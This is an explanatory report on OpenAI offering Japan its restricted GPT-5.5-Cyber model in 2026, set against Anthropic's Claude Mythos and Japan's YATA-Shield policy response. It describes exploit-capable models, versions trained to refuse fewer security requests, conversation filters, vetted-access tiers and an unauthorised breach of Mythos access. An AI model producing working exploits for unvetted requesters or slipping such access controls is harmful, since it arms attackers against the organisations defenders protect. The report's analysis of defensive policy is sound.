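# OpenAI's offer of a restricted cybersecurity AI model to Japan

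## The people, institutions and technical terms behind the announcement

On Thursday 21 May 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said in Tokyo that it would provide Japan's government and some Japanese companies with GPT-5.5-Cyber, an AI model for finding and fixing flaws in software. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who sits on OpenAI's board, represented the company. OpenAI would limit who could use the model and would audit what they did with it. Kyodo News reported the offer to the government and companies. Asahi Shimbun's *OpenAI to provide latest cybersecurity AI model to Japanese firms* also cited Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and described the model's performance as comparable to that of Claude Mythos, a restricted model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

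GPT-5.5-Cyber was then two weeks old. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), dated 7 May, announced a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as telecommunications, finance and medicine. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described the model as a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general model. It turns down fewer requests for help with security work, many of which ordinary chatbots refuse.

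### From a flaw to its repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break in or cause damage. Most flaws, such as a button in the wrong colour, are not vulnerabilities because an attacker can't use them this way.

Suppose a company sells software that shops use to refund card payments. Before paying out, the software checks that the refund is no larger than the purchase. But it takes a fraction of a second to record each refund, and in that time a second request for the same purchase also passes the check. A customer who spent 5,000 yen and sends two refund requests at once gets 10,000 yen back. The flaw has been in the software since it went on sale in January, and nobody has noticed.

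On 1 March a thief notices the flaw. He writes a short program that buys something cheap, sends the paired requests and repeats this all night. His program is an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability. The vulnerability is at this point a zero-day, because the software's maker does not know about it and has had zero days to repair it. On 20 March an auditor at a bank finds the same flaw and reports it privately to the maker. It is still a zero-day because no repair exists yet, though some people use the term only for flaws the maker does not know about. On 3 April the maker releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. This patch is a few lines of code that make the second request wait until the first is recorded. One shop installs it that evening. Another, which updates its till software once a month, installs it on 30 April.

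The second shop was open to theft for 60 days: 19 before any defender knew of the flaw, 14 while the maker wrote and tested a patch, and 27 before someone installed it. The last period carried an added risk because, once a patch is public, an attacker who had never heard of the flaw can compare the old and new versions, see which lines changed, and work out what the flaw was.

A model that is good at finding flaws and writing repairs could greatly shorten the first two stretches. It does much less for the third, which depends on people at the shop. In June 2026, the Japanese technology group SoftBank was launching a "patching service" with OpenAI's technology for 3,000 companies behind infrastructure such as airports and power systems (AP, 2026). The service first looks for weaknesses and then works out what the company has to do to fix them. Learning of a flaw early also helps, because a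 defender who knows on day one can switch off refunds until the patch arrives. By November the Japanese government was seeking that kind of warning, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms*.

### Why the same model serves attackers

The thief could use everything in the auditor's method. Like him, she has to send paired requests, first to prove that the flaw is real and again after 3 April to check that the patch works, so she also needs an exploit. If each of them asked an AI model to search the refund software for flaws and write a program demonstrating one, their requests could be identical. Security people call such a tool dual-use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. A company that offers the model often can't tell from the wording of a request which use is intended, so it has to look at who is asking.

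News reports in spring 2026 described how these models help both defenders and hackers. In April, OpenAI demonstrated an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 cyber defenders from across the US federal government. At the time, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) described "big gains for defenders and frightening advances for malicious hackers". Reuters' *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says* (2026) said that models that code at a high level had already given hackers an unprecedented ability to find weaknesses and devise ways to exploit them. Reuters added that one defence for banks and other companies at risk is early access to models that only trusted partners can use.

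The case for rationing is that it gives defenders a head start. If the bank's auditor had had a capable model in February and the thief had not, the software's maker might have released its patch before the thief noticed the flaw. The advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and it depends on who is given access. A bank that finds a flaw in software it bought usually cannot repair it and has to wait for the maker, so giving access only to banks would leave the 14-day stretch about the same length. OpenAI vets users through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and The Next Web's *OpenAI gives Japan’s megabanks its newest model for cyber defence* (2026) described Japan's largest banks as joining through this kind of verification.

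### Paul Nakasone

Nakasone led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from May 2018 to 2 February 2024, according to his official biography, U.S. Department of War's *Retired General Paul M. Nakasone*. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Cyber Command carries out the military's operations in cyberspace, including attacks. On 13 June 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Nakasone had joined its board. His first assignment was to the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions.

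People in Tokyo knew Nakasone for warning Japan's government about a security breach. In the autumn of 2020, the NSA discovered that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defence networks, according to The Washington Post's *China hacked Japan’s sensitive defense networks, officials say* (2023). In *China Hacked Japan’s Military Networks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) quoted the Post's account of how Nakasone and Matthew Pottinger, then the White House deputy national security adviser, "raced to Tokyo". They briefed the defence minister, who was worried enough to arrange for them to alert the prime minister in person.

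The account relies on current and former officials who would not give their names, and the Japanese government did not endorse it. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the government's chief spokesman said Japan could not confirm whether any security information had leaked, and The Japan Times (2023) reported a similar statement from the defence minister about top secret information. Both statements concern leaks and leave open whether the break-in happened, because an intruder can spend months inside a network without anyone being able to show afterwards what was taken.

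If the *Post*'s sources are right, Nakasone told Japan's leaders in 2020 how badly they needed a defensive tool, and in 2026 he offered them one. He also has a family tie to the country. In a reflection that the NSA published while he was its director, he described his father as a second-generation Japanese American of Okinawan descent who grew up in Hawaii. By May 2026 he had been out of government for more than two years, and he came on behalf of OpenAI, with no authority to speak for Washington.

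### The active cyber defence law and the agencies

The *Post* also reported in 2023 that Tokyo had strengthened its defences since the breach, but that remaining gaps could slow information sharing with the Pentagon. Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 had called for cyber capabilities at least equal to those of the leading Western countries, and for "active cyber defence", which means acting against an attacker before serious damage occurs.

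Parliament passed the legislation in May 2025. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report intrusions to the government, and lets the government collect and analyse data about communications that cross Japan's borders, such as the addresses of the machines involved, but not the content of messages. Police, and in more serious cases the Self-Defense Forces, may access and disable servers that attackers are using, normally with prior approval from an independent commission. The government is phasing in these powers and plans to have them fully in operation in 2027. The powers are mostly for detecting and stopping attackers. Companies such as banks and power companies, along with their suppliers, are still largely responsible for finding flaws in the companies' own software, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant for that work.

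Four public bodies come up repeatedly in connection with the offer. The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO), part of the Cabinet Secretariat, took over from an earlier centre in July 2025. It coordinates cybersecurity across government, sets security standards for ministries and audits them. It mostly leaves the supervision of private companies to the ministry or agency in charge of each sector.

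In finance that is the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which licenses and inspects banks, insurers and securities firms and can order them to fix weak systems. It gave such an order to Mizuho, one of the country's three largest banks, in 2021 after a run of system failures. Its minister, Satsuki Katayama, is also the minister of finance. She met Kwon on 29 May 2026 and told reporters afterwards that OpenAI would give certain financial institutions access to the model (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026).

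Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) studies safety evaluation and standards but has no power to license or forbid anything. It was set up in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The Cabinet Office and the ministries set its direction, according to its activity report for fiscal 2025. A comparison on its website gives it 31 staff, some of whom hold other posts, against more than 200 at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It also lists 380 million yen from a supplementary budget for Japan AISI and an initial £100 million for the UK AISI. Those sums probably cover different periods, but that alone can't explain so wide a gap. The comparison lists privileged access to the leading models for the UK AISI but not for Japan AISI.

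Japan AISI signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 29 May. According to the institute's notice of the signing, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the two sides agreed to exchange views and explore cooperation on safety evaluation and cybersecurity. The published summary contains no commitment by OpenAI to let the institute test a model.

The fourth body, the Digital Agency, builds and runs shared computer systems for the government. It has existed since 2021, answers to the prime minister, and can make formal recommendations to other ministries about their systems. It matters here because of its earlier dealings with OpenAI.

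In May 2026, Masaaki Taira, a ruling-party lawmaker and former digital minister, explained how he expected the security bodies to work together. In Adnkronos' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”*, an interview by the Japanese news agency Jiji, he said finance would come first because attackers are especially likely to target it. The NCO and Japan AISI would support the FSA. For the rest of critical infrastructure, he pointed to a public-private council for active cyber defence, led by the NCO. This was one politician's plan, but it shows why the finance minister so often announced news of access to the model.

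### What OpenAI already had in Japan

OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in April 2024, its first in Asia. On 2 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with Japan's Digital Agency, which would offer government employees Gennai, an AI tool running on OpenAI's technology. The name plays on "gen AI" and on Hiraga Gennai, an eighteenth-century Japanese inventor. OpenAI also said it would explore certification under ISMAP, the Japanese government's scheme for assessing the security of cloud services before it buys them.

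Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025) added that the agency was considering developing an application with OpenAI for administrative work and hoped other ministries would adopt such services from fiscal 2026. The collaboration concerned office work and public services and did not include a model for finding vulnerabilities, but it gave OpenAI a working relationship with the Japanese state before the offer of May 2026.

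OpenAI also set up a joint venture with SoftBank's domestic telecoms arm in November 2025. According to Zawya, the venture was to sell the patching service in Japan the following June.

The Digital Agency did not tie Gennai to one supplier. Its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of three Japanese-made models, from NTT Data, Fujitsu and the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, on a Japanese company's cloud. Staff at several ministries compare answers without knowing which model produced each, and pick the one they prefer. The agency gives Japan's technological independence in AI as one of its reasons.

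## How Claude Mythos led Japan to seek restricted AI models, April to May 2026

### Anthropic's announcement of 7 April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Over the previous few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos found nearly all of them without human guidance.

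Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take over the machine.

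Many of the other flaws had no patch yet. For those, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had them in April.

A blog post about Mythos had already leaked by accident. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the post's warning of a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic withheld Mythos because of this risk, as it did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous output. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first.

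In the meantime, Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but the announcement did not name them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

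All the named partners were American. Japanese companies would still benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers fixed flaws, because they use the same products. But Japanese banks also depend on software that domestic suppliers wrote for them, and none of the named partners had an obvious reason to search that software for flaws.

### From American banks to Japan's prime minister

Japan's ruling party took up the matter after American officials began worrying about their own banks. *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年6月号* (2026), a news digest from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), lists a Bloomberg report of 10 April that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called the heads of American banks to an emergency meeting about Anthropic's model. In the Jiji interview carried by Adnkronos, Masaaki Taira, who leads the cybersecurity headquarters of the ruling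 Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), said that news of such talks in mid-April led the party to draft an emergency proposal.

The FSA acted before the prime minister. On 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, it brought together public bodies and financial companies to discuss AI-related threats.

At an informal meeting of cabinet members on Tuesday 12 May, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, to put together government measures as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). Matsumoto spoke of Mythos only as a threat, telling reporters afterwards that the government had to stop people from using it to find weaknesses in Japan's systems and break into them.

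On the same day, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and discussed Japan's possible use of Mythos. On 22 May, Katayama said Bessent had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access within two weeks of the meeting, which would have meant by 26 May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Her account does not include a commitment from Anthropic.

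A US cabinet member, rather than Anthropic, told Japan when it could use the company's model. Anthropic had said in April that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Taira told Adnkronos that a senior Anthropic official had promised him the company would cooperate in any way it could. But he thought governments had to be involved because the risks now extended to diplomacy and security, which companies could not judge. He wanted the prime minister's office to work with the White House.

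Taira handed the LDP's proposal to Takaichi on Thursday 14 May. She described the work of finding vulnerabilities as a "race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos “Race Against Time* (2026). The proposal called for stronger defences at all critical infrastructure operators, starting with finance, and for a working group that would include technology companies and online financial services. The FSA had announced such a group two days earlier, and it first met that Thursday, so the party and the regulator had probably coordinated.

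By then Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, were seeking access to Mythos. Takahiro Anno, who leads the opposition party Team Mirai, complained that the government had been slow. He pointed out that Britain had called on its financial institutions to act about a week after Anthropic's announcement, while Takaichi had taken five weeks to issue an instruction. The criticism is fair to the cabinet but less fair to the FSA, given its April meeting.

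### The working group of 14 May

The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) lists 34 participants. Six are financial companies: the three big banks, Seven Bank, Rakuten Bank and Japan Exchange Group, which runs the Tokyo stock exchange. Another 12 are technology suppliers, including Anthropic's Japanese arm and OpenAI. The rest are 11 industry bodies, representing groups from regional banks to insurers, and five public bodies: the FSA, the finance ministry, the Bank of Japan, the NCO and Japan AISI.

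The FSA tasked the group with reaching a shared understanding of the threats from more capable AI and working out a joint response. The response required the suppliers, since they are the ones who can repair the software they sell to banks. NTT Data, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and IBM Japan all took part.

OpenAI met Japan's largest banks and their regulator, the FSA, a week before its offer of 21 May. The FSA does not disclose what the group discusses, saying that it involves cybersecurity information, and there is no public record of whether anyone raised GPT-5.5-Cyber.

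### Project YATA-Shield

The government adopted its package on 18 May, six days after Takaichi's instruction. Senior officials from the NCO, the National Police Agency, the FSA, the Digital Agency, the Defence Ministry and other bodies approved it at their first joint meeting on the subject, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. The package covers 15 sectors. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, the sacred mirror in Japan's imperial regalia, because officials wanted the country to see the threat accurately.

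Slides from the health ministry (厚生労働省), *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, reproduce the NCO's summary of the package. Under the heading of recent advances in AI, the summary says that Anthropic limits Mythos to large technology companies, critical infrastructure and the like, and that OpenAI gives GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited number of verified users. So the Japanese government already knew about OpenAI's model and the limits on access to it three days before Nakasone offered it in Tokyo.

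The summary lists nine measures, five of them about finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The first is closer cooperation with foreign governments and "Big Tech". Any attempt to get restricted models would fall under this measure, but the summary does not list the models the government wanted or a deadline for getting them.

The second measure is an alert to software vendors. The government wants them to use advanced AI to find vulnerabilities early, and to reduce the number in a product before releasing it. After release, it wants them to track new vulnerabilities and to write patches and get them to customers early. IPA summarises this as "secure by design", which means building security into software from the start.

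The third assigns Japan AISI to provide technical support. According to IPA, the institute will also promote safety evaluations of AI models and work with partners abroad. To evaluate a restricted model, it would first need the developer to give it access.

The fourth is to promote the development of technology, and the fifth is to use advanced AI to strengthen Japan's ability to deal with cyberattacks. The summary gives no details of either.

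The other four measures concern the organisations that have to defend themselves. One is the alert 内閣官房国家サイバー統括室's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), which the NCO and eight other government bodies issued on the same day. They addressed it to infrastructure operators in the critical sectors and their associations, local governments, companies covered by a 2022 economic security law, and defence contractors.

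The officials ask senior managers to take charge and to treat security as a necessary investment with its own budget and staff. Most of the practical requests are familiar. Operators should know what equipment they have, control who can log in, keep backups and plan how to carry on during an attack. The officials cite the UK AISI, which had tested Mythos and still stressed basics such as regular updates and access controls. They also take advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that operators should be able to cut their outside connections, keep essential services running, and restore damaged systems while still cut off.

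The requests about patching respond more directly to Mythos. The officials expect AI to produce many more vulnerability reports at once and to leave much less time before attackers exploit the flaws. They ask operators to review known but unrepaired flaws, gather information on new ones, and patch quickly in order of risk. They also recommend deciding in advance how to make these choices. For example, a hospital may have to take a system offline to patch it, so it helps to decide who can approve that before a dangerous flaw is found.

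Japan also plans to start with finance and then extend the work to other sectors. On 22 May the FSA asked financial institutions to respond quickly to Mythos and similar models, and told them to consider shutting systems down themselves if they could not otherwise stop an attack. Other ministries were already warning their own sectors. Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (2026) covered a meeting on 21 May between the communications ministry and representatives of telecoms companies, broadcasters and local governments. A week later, the transport ministry's (国土交通省) *ＡＩ性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026) warned operators in the ministry's sectors not to assume that a network is safe because it has no connection to the internet.

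The government also promises help with training. In the alert it points operators to existing courses, including a practical cyber defence exercise called CYDER.

The last measure covers the government's own systems. Heads of government bodies are to make sure their organisations carry out the basic measures and apply patches faster, and to review how they manage patching. The bodies themselves and the NCO will audit progress.

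### What companies had to do by law

For private companies, the package consisted of requests. The alert asks operators to carry out the basic measures and only recommends some more ambitious ones, such as "zero trust" systems, which check every attempt at access even from inside the organisation, and searching for intruders who may already have got in.

*Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) accurately reports that the government also urged operators, agencies and vendors to strengthen their defences with advanced AI tools. In the alert to operators, however, this advice comes second to the basics. The officials also caution that operators using such AI must manage the risk of leaking information or having their data used to train a model.

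The alert sets no penalties. The ministries say they will check on progress and ask operators to cooperate. They also ask operators to report incidents and signs of incidents to the NCO through the ministry in charge of their sector. The duty to report intrusions comes from the active cyber defence law of 2025, which the government was still phasing in. Banks had another reason to comply because the FSA can order them to fix weak systems.

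The government may have relied on requests partly because it had no common standard to enforce. The law firm bulletin *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (清水 and 石川, 2026) explains that security requirements had varied between sectors and companies. The government's existing plan listed the sectors it covered but did not name each operator.

Takaichi's cybersecurity headquarters adopted unified standards on 31 July, and the two lawyers expected them to take effect in October. The standards cover 16 sectors, and ministries will have to specify which operators are included. Even these standards mainly bind government bodies. They specify what ministries should put in each sector's rules, and affect companies through those rules.

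### The case for early access

On the programme's web page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised defenders a "head start". It later wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, dated 2 June 2026, that it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

This gave Japan a reason to hurry. Even if Japanese organisations had gained access on 26 May, the last day of the period Bessent reportedly mentioned, they would have started seven weeks after Anthropic announced the programme. During those weeks, nobody would have used Mythos on software that only Japanese companies could inspect.

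Taira also had a political reason. He expected AI developers to keep more of their models for trusted partners, and told Adnkronos that Japan must not be left out and should work with like-minded countries to strengthen its negotiating position. He was confident that the companies would cooperate, because the LDP had built relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had avoided the European Union's extensive regulation. Access did seem to depend on who was asking. China had sought Anthropic's newest AI and been refused, according to the headline of a New York Times report of 12 May listed by IPA.

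But it isn't clear how much of a head start restricting Mythos gave defenders. On 21 April, two weeks after Mythos was announced, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to it. According to IPA, they got in through an outside supplier's systems. IPA also summarises Google research, published on 12 May, which found that attackers were already using AI to look for zero-days before Mythos became widely known. Taira said that some earlier models had similar abilities, so Japan could start work without waiting for Mythos. But attackers didn't have to wait either, so the argument for early access depends on how much better Mythos was than the models they could already use.

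A larger difficulty is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. By early June, Anthropic's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, about 200 each. If a company had one specialist who needed a day to confirm each flaw and report it to the code's maintainers, 200 flaws would take nearly ten months of working days. That is longer than the shortest head start Anthropic expected, and the patches would still have to be written and installed.

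Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and patching. It planned to shift its help towards that work, and many partners were already using Mythos to write patches. This should help companies that control their own code more than it helps banks that buy theirs from a supplier.

The Japanese package asks vendors to issue patches early and operators to install them quickly, which deals with this problem more directly than a new model could. 坂本 (2026) came to a similar view on the day of OpenAI's offer in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research. According to the analysis, no decisive defence against such models existed yet, and companies had to carry out the same essential measures as before, but faster.

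## What GPT-5.5-Cyber can do and how it was tested

The model that Nakasone offered Japan on 21 May, a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public in April. When OpenAI launched the preview, it said it had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI released a more capable version on 22 June.

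### Fewer refusals

OpenAI had taken a similar step with its previous model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated 14 April, introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work. It refused fewer requests than GPT-5.4 and could examine compiled software, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell programs, without the source code that the programmers wrote. That is useful to a bank whose supplier doesn't share its source code. GPT-5.5 came out nine days after GPT-5.4-Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks after that.

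OpenAI restricts ordinary users of GPT-5.5 in two ways. It trains the model to decline some requests, and it runs separate filters that screen the conversation and can cut it off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the filters while testing whether models could turn known flaws into working exploits. With the filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no working exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action. Vetted defenders get looser filters, and OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to decline fewer requests.

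Once the maker of the refund software releases the patch, a bank's security team might want a program that demonstrates the old flaw, to make sure the patch works. Going by the examples OpenAI published, standard GPT-5.5 would decline to write one and might offer to check which version the bank has installed. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber would write the program for use in a closed test environment. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run it against a live system that the team has permission to test. Some requests, such as stealing passwords or attacking someone else's systems, stay off limits even at the vetted levels.

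GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused many security requests, and security researchers complained about it. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported results on a set of sensitive security requests that the company had written. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of them, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. The test measures how often a model complies, so the gap mostly reflects fewer refusals.

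### Reviewing, confirming, ranking and repairing

OpenAI advised defenders to start with GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access for most security work, including reviewing code, ranking flaws by urgency, studying malicious software and checking patches. It recommended GPT-5.5-Cyber only for teams whose authorised requests GPT-5.5 still refused, mainly those that attack their own organisation's systems to test the defences.

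According to OpenAI's announcement of the June update, *Daybreak* (2026), the newer version can both find security flaws and repair them. It reads a large body of code and picks out the parts that matter for security. When it suspects a flaw, it checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, because a flaw in a function the program never uses is less urgent. It then tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the software. If that works, it drafts a patch, tests it and assembles the evidence for a person to review.

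The model saves people the most time by confirming flaws. A model that only reads code will report many apparent flaws that turn out to be harmless, and a specialist has to check each one. A working demonstration shows that the flaw is real. Ordinary safeguards are also most likely to block requests for such demonstrations, which is the practical reason for a version that refuses less. Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor quoted in the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), thought the preview's usefulness for multi-step work mattered more than its gains on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their models.

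### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a safety report dated 23 April 2026, gives the fullest account of testing. It covers GPT-5.5 rather than the Cyber version, but the May preview of the Cyber version was about as capable, so the results are a fair guide to what Japan was offered.

OpenAI built 15 simulated networks and gave the model 16 attempts to carry out a complete intrusion in each, recording a pass if at least one attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15, and GPT-5.4 passed 11. This scoring is generous because a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts gets the same mark as one that succeeds every time. At least one network had working defences that temporarily locked the model out if it set off too many alarms. Of the two models, only GPT-5.5 passed on that network.

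In the test closest to real research, GPT-5.5 searched for new vulnerabilities in widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, over several days and with a large amount of computing power. People supervised the searches and sometimes redirected them. The model found credible leads and reproduced crashes, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this to weak judgement about which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, one level below "Critical".

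Outside testers also had early access. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on 11 long attack tasks. GPT-5.5 solved seven of them at least once, compared with five for GPT-5.4, but its average success rate across attempts was only 26%. Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the model and found a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. This assessment is much less favorable than the result of 14 networks out of 15, and the 16 attempts probably explain part of the difference.

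### The UK AISI's tests of both companies' models

The UK AISI, not the developers, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on the same kinds of task. Its simpler tasks ask a model to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the hardest of these, the early version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the results don't show which model is better at these tasks. Its success rate rose to 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

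A larger test called "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The early Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

OpenAI's system card gave GPT-5.5 one success in ten, Axios reported two in ten in early May, and the UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave three in ten. Newer versions of the model or repeated runs could explain the increase.

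By then the UK AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had failed to solve Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would split the successes six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the models really differ, but it also rests on ten attempts.

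Neither simulation had anyone defending it. The model began with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations without human help, but said it could not tell how the model would perform against a well-defended one. The tests also don't show how GPT-5.5 would perform against strong defences.

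### The update of 22 June

With the June update, OpenAI published scores on three benchmarks that outside researchers created. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* compared them with those of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had replaced Mythos Preview earlier that month.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
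| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | no score listed |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | no score listed |

The claim to have beaten Mythos therefore rests on CyberGym, which is a public benchmark, although Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* called it internal. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, all long since patched. In the main task, the model receives a description of a flaw and must write an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one.

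GPT-5.5-Cyber led Mythos 5 by only 1.8 percentage points, or about 27 of 1,507 flaws, and each company seems to have produced its own figure. The site VibecodeHQ copied the Mythos 5 score from an Anthropic chart. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) noted that Anthropic had used its own testing setup and counted single attempts for the older Mythos Preview, which scored 83%. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of attempts or a computing budget, so a difference in setup could account for the whole lead.

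The best models may also have little room left to improve on the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the group said it suspected the best models had essentially reached the ceiling. If so, scores in the mid-80s are a poor guide to which model is better.

ExploitGym is a harder test, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must build an exploit that runs its own code on the target. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that only such an exploit can reach, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. In the original study, each model had one two-hour attempt with the usual software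 protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120.

Those 120 successes are a success rate of 13.4%. OpenAI's June figure for the same model was nearly twice as high, at 25.95%, so OpenAI must have run the test or counted successes differently. Its 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore cannot be compared directly with the 17.5% that Mythos Preview scored in the original study. Extra time alone can raise a score considerably. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per flaw, its successes were still climbing well after the second hour. Comparing OpenAI's own results with each other is more reliable. Assuming the company tested both of its models in the same way, the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber built about 50% more exploits than GPT-5.5, a large gain in ability that goes well beyond fewer refusals.

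In the same study, Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successes with standard protections on, such as shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory. Mythos Preview went from 157 successes to 45, and GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. These protections are fixed features of the software, and nobody was watching the system or responding to the attack.

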